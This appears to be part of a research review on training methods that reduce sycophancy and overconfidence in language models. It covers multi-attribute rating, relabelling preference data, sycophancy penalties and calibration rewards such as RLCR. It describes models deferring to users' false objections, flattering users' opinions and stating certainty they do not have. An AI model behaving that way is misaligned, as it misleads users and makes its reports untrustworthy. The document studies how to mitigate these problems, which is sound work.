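Developers can have raters score several qualities instead of making one overall choice. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored roughly 37,000 responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

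*HelpSteer2* (2024) uses the same kinds of scores and also has raters report how sure they are of their correctness rating. They can mark themselves unsure when they can't verify key information, which gives them the "I can't tell" option they need for an obscure tax rule. However, this option doesn't record how confident the response sounds.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a more detailed way to judge correctness. Raters research each sentence online, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker, and mark it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They can skip a sentence they can't evaluate.

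These methods could help indirectly with both overconfidence and sycophancy, because a developer can give more weight to correctness. But neither HelpSteer dataset has a score for confidence or deference. A reward that combined a dataset's scores could still favour a firm tone or agreement with the user if these made responses seem more helpful to raters.

Asking for separate scores also doesn't ensure that raters judge each quality separately. In *HelpSteer2*, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, so either score accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Raters may find correct answers helpful, or their general impression of an answer may influence both scores. The second seemed to happen when Hosking and colleagues' workers marked irrelevant answers as less factual. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having raters score answers that are correct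 but unhelpful, such as a long history of Canberra in reply to a question about Australia's capital.

A developer could add separate scales for confidence and agreement, but there is no direct evidence on whether this would reduce overconfidence or sycophancy, or whether reducing one would increase the other.

### Changing the labels

Developers can also correct labels after raters have finished. Movva and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. Voters usually preferred the answer that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data.

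On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its scores on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. The researchers trained only a reward model, so they didn't show how a chatbot trained with it would behave.

Relabelling also changed the ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's scores with the corrected labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who uses an uncorrected ranking to choose between models could therefore reward the same mistake again.

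This experiment was about refusals, not confidence or deference. The method would be harder to apply to confidence, because the right label depends on the question. An answer that complies with a dangerous request is nearly always worse than one that refuses, but a hedged answer isn't always better than a firm one. Movva and colleagues' feature for uncertainty in HH-RLHF includes both honest doubt and dodging the question. Reversing every label where an answer with this feature lost would reward both.

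To correct for deference, a developer would have to find the pairs where raters preferred false agreement to a correction, and leave warranted agreement alone. Blank and colleagues reversed labels in bulk without making this distinction.

### Penalising agreement

A penalty on agreement changes the reward but not the labels. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on a reward model's internal activity to give each reply a sycophancy score. Like Shapira and colleagues' penalty, theirs subtracts a multiple of this score from the reward. They set the multiple so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

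They trained the probe on about 400 examples. When they used only questions of opinion, the probe learned to penalise any agreement, which would include agreeing that the Earth is round. They therefore added questions about whether film reviews were positive or negative, and counted agreement as sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong.

To test the penalty, the researchers had a language model comment on 300 poems. The user expressed a liking for the poem, expressed a dislike of it, or gave no opinion. For each request, the researchers used best-of-N selection from up to 32 comments. GPT-4 then judged whether stating an opinion had made the comment more positive than the one given without an opinion.

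Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy as the gap between how often a model was more positive about poems the user liked and how often it was more positive about poems the user disliked. For example, the model Starling-LM was more positive for 70% of poems the user liked and 7% of those they disliked, a gap of 63 points. As the researchers chose from more comments, the gap grew with the ordinary reward from a model called UltraRM but shrank with the penalty.

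The penalty targets deference, and the researchers did not test its effect on confidence. That effect is worth checking because the non-sycophantic replies in the poem examples used to train the probe were neutral comments. The penalty might therefore favour bland comments over honest criticism, and the gap would shrink in either case. The penalty also wouldn't remove a reward model's preference for firm answers.

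Some reward models may need the penalty less. Choosing comments with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, though adding it reduced sycophancy further.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Leng and colleagues' corrections adjust a model's confidence using scores from a reward model, which may itself prefer the wrong answer. Where questions have an answer key, developers can avoid this problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

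c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The model does best by stating 70%. When its stated confidence is accurate, its average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

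Without the c at the start of the formula, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The choice of penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knew was wrong would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points with an ordinary reward for right answers and 3 with RLCR. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. The RLCR model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, while the other model's did not.

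On six other sets of questions, the gap fell from 46 points to 21, which is a large improvement but still a high average error. The model's stated confidence was also sometimes high for several contradictory answers to the same question.

The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports attempts to train another model with a similar reward. In the longest run, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune these runs, and a different method, supervised fine-tuning, reduced the calibration error to about three points.

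*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a possible reason. This kind of training compares several of the model's answers to the same question, so the model can only learn from confidence levels it already uses. If every answer states 92%, there is no answer with a lower number to reward more highly.

RLCR addresses confidence, but Damani and colleagues didn't test it with users who object. In principle, a model could learn from the same formula how far to give way. If an objection should lower its confidence in an answer from 80% to 63%, the average reward for keeping the answer and stating 63% would be about 0.40. The average for switching to the only alternative and stating 37% would be about 0.14. The highest-scoring reply therefore keeps the answer and admits more doubt, but raters who reward both firmness and agreement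 prefer other replies to this kind. Developers would need training questions with both right and wrong objections to teach this behavior.

A model's tone may also not match its stated confidence, as when it reports 63% confidence after three paragraphs that sound completely certain. If developers then trained it on ordinary preferences, raters' dislike of doubt could undo some of the improvement.

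### Can fixing one problem make the other worse?

Reducing deference can make a model less likely to correct its wrong answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested methods that change a model during training or while it is answering. Methods that made models better at resisting unsupported objections often made them worse at accepting real evidence. This sometimes happened even when the researchers trained for both behaviours at once. The two behaviours seem to rely on overlapping parts of the model.

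*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar pattern across models. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%, respectively. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake. Opus 5 looks much better on a test that only counts deference to users, but it hardly distinguished between the user and the reliable source.

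Some sycophancy may mask a model's tendency to react too little to evidence. Suppose the evidence should raise a model's confidence in a claim from 40% to 70%, but the model raises it only to 50%. If the user also believes the claim, sycophancy might push the model to 60%, which is closer to the right figure but for a bad reason. *BASIL* (2025) found such accidental improvements in models that reacted too little to evidence. Removing only the sycophancy would make these models' beliefs less accurate.

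The trade-off may be avoidable. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested a method called SMART on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Models trained with SMART resisted sycophancy well and still accepted 65% to 80% of these corrections, more than with any other method tested on two of the three models.

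Letting models reason for longer may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had too little space to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. With enough space, the two no longer fell together, and challenges led to more self-correction than sycophancy. The paper recommends reporting both rates. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and abandons 10% of those answers when challenged, it loses eight and would have to fix 40% of its 20 wrong answers to break even.

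There is less evidence on whether making a model less overconfident makes it more sycophantic. Kumaran and colleagues found that models changed their answers more readily when they were less sure of them, so a model that learns to say "70%" instead of "certainly" might also learn to change its answers more often when challenged. Researchers could test this by training a model with RLCR and then challenging both its right and wrong answers.
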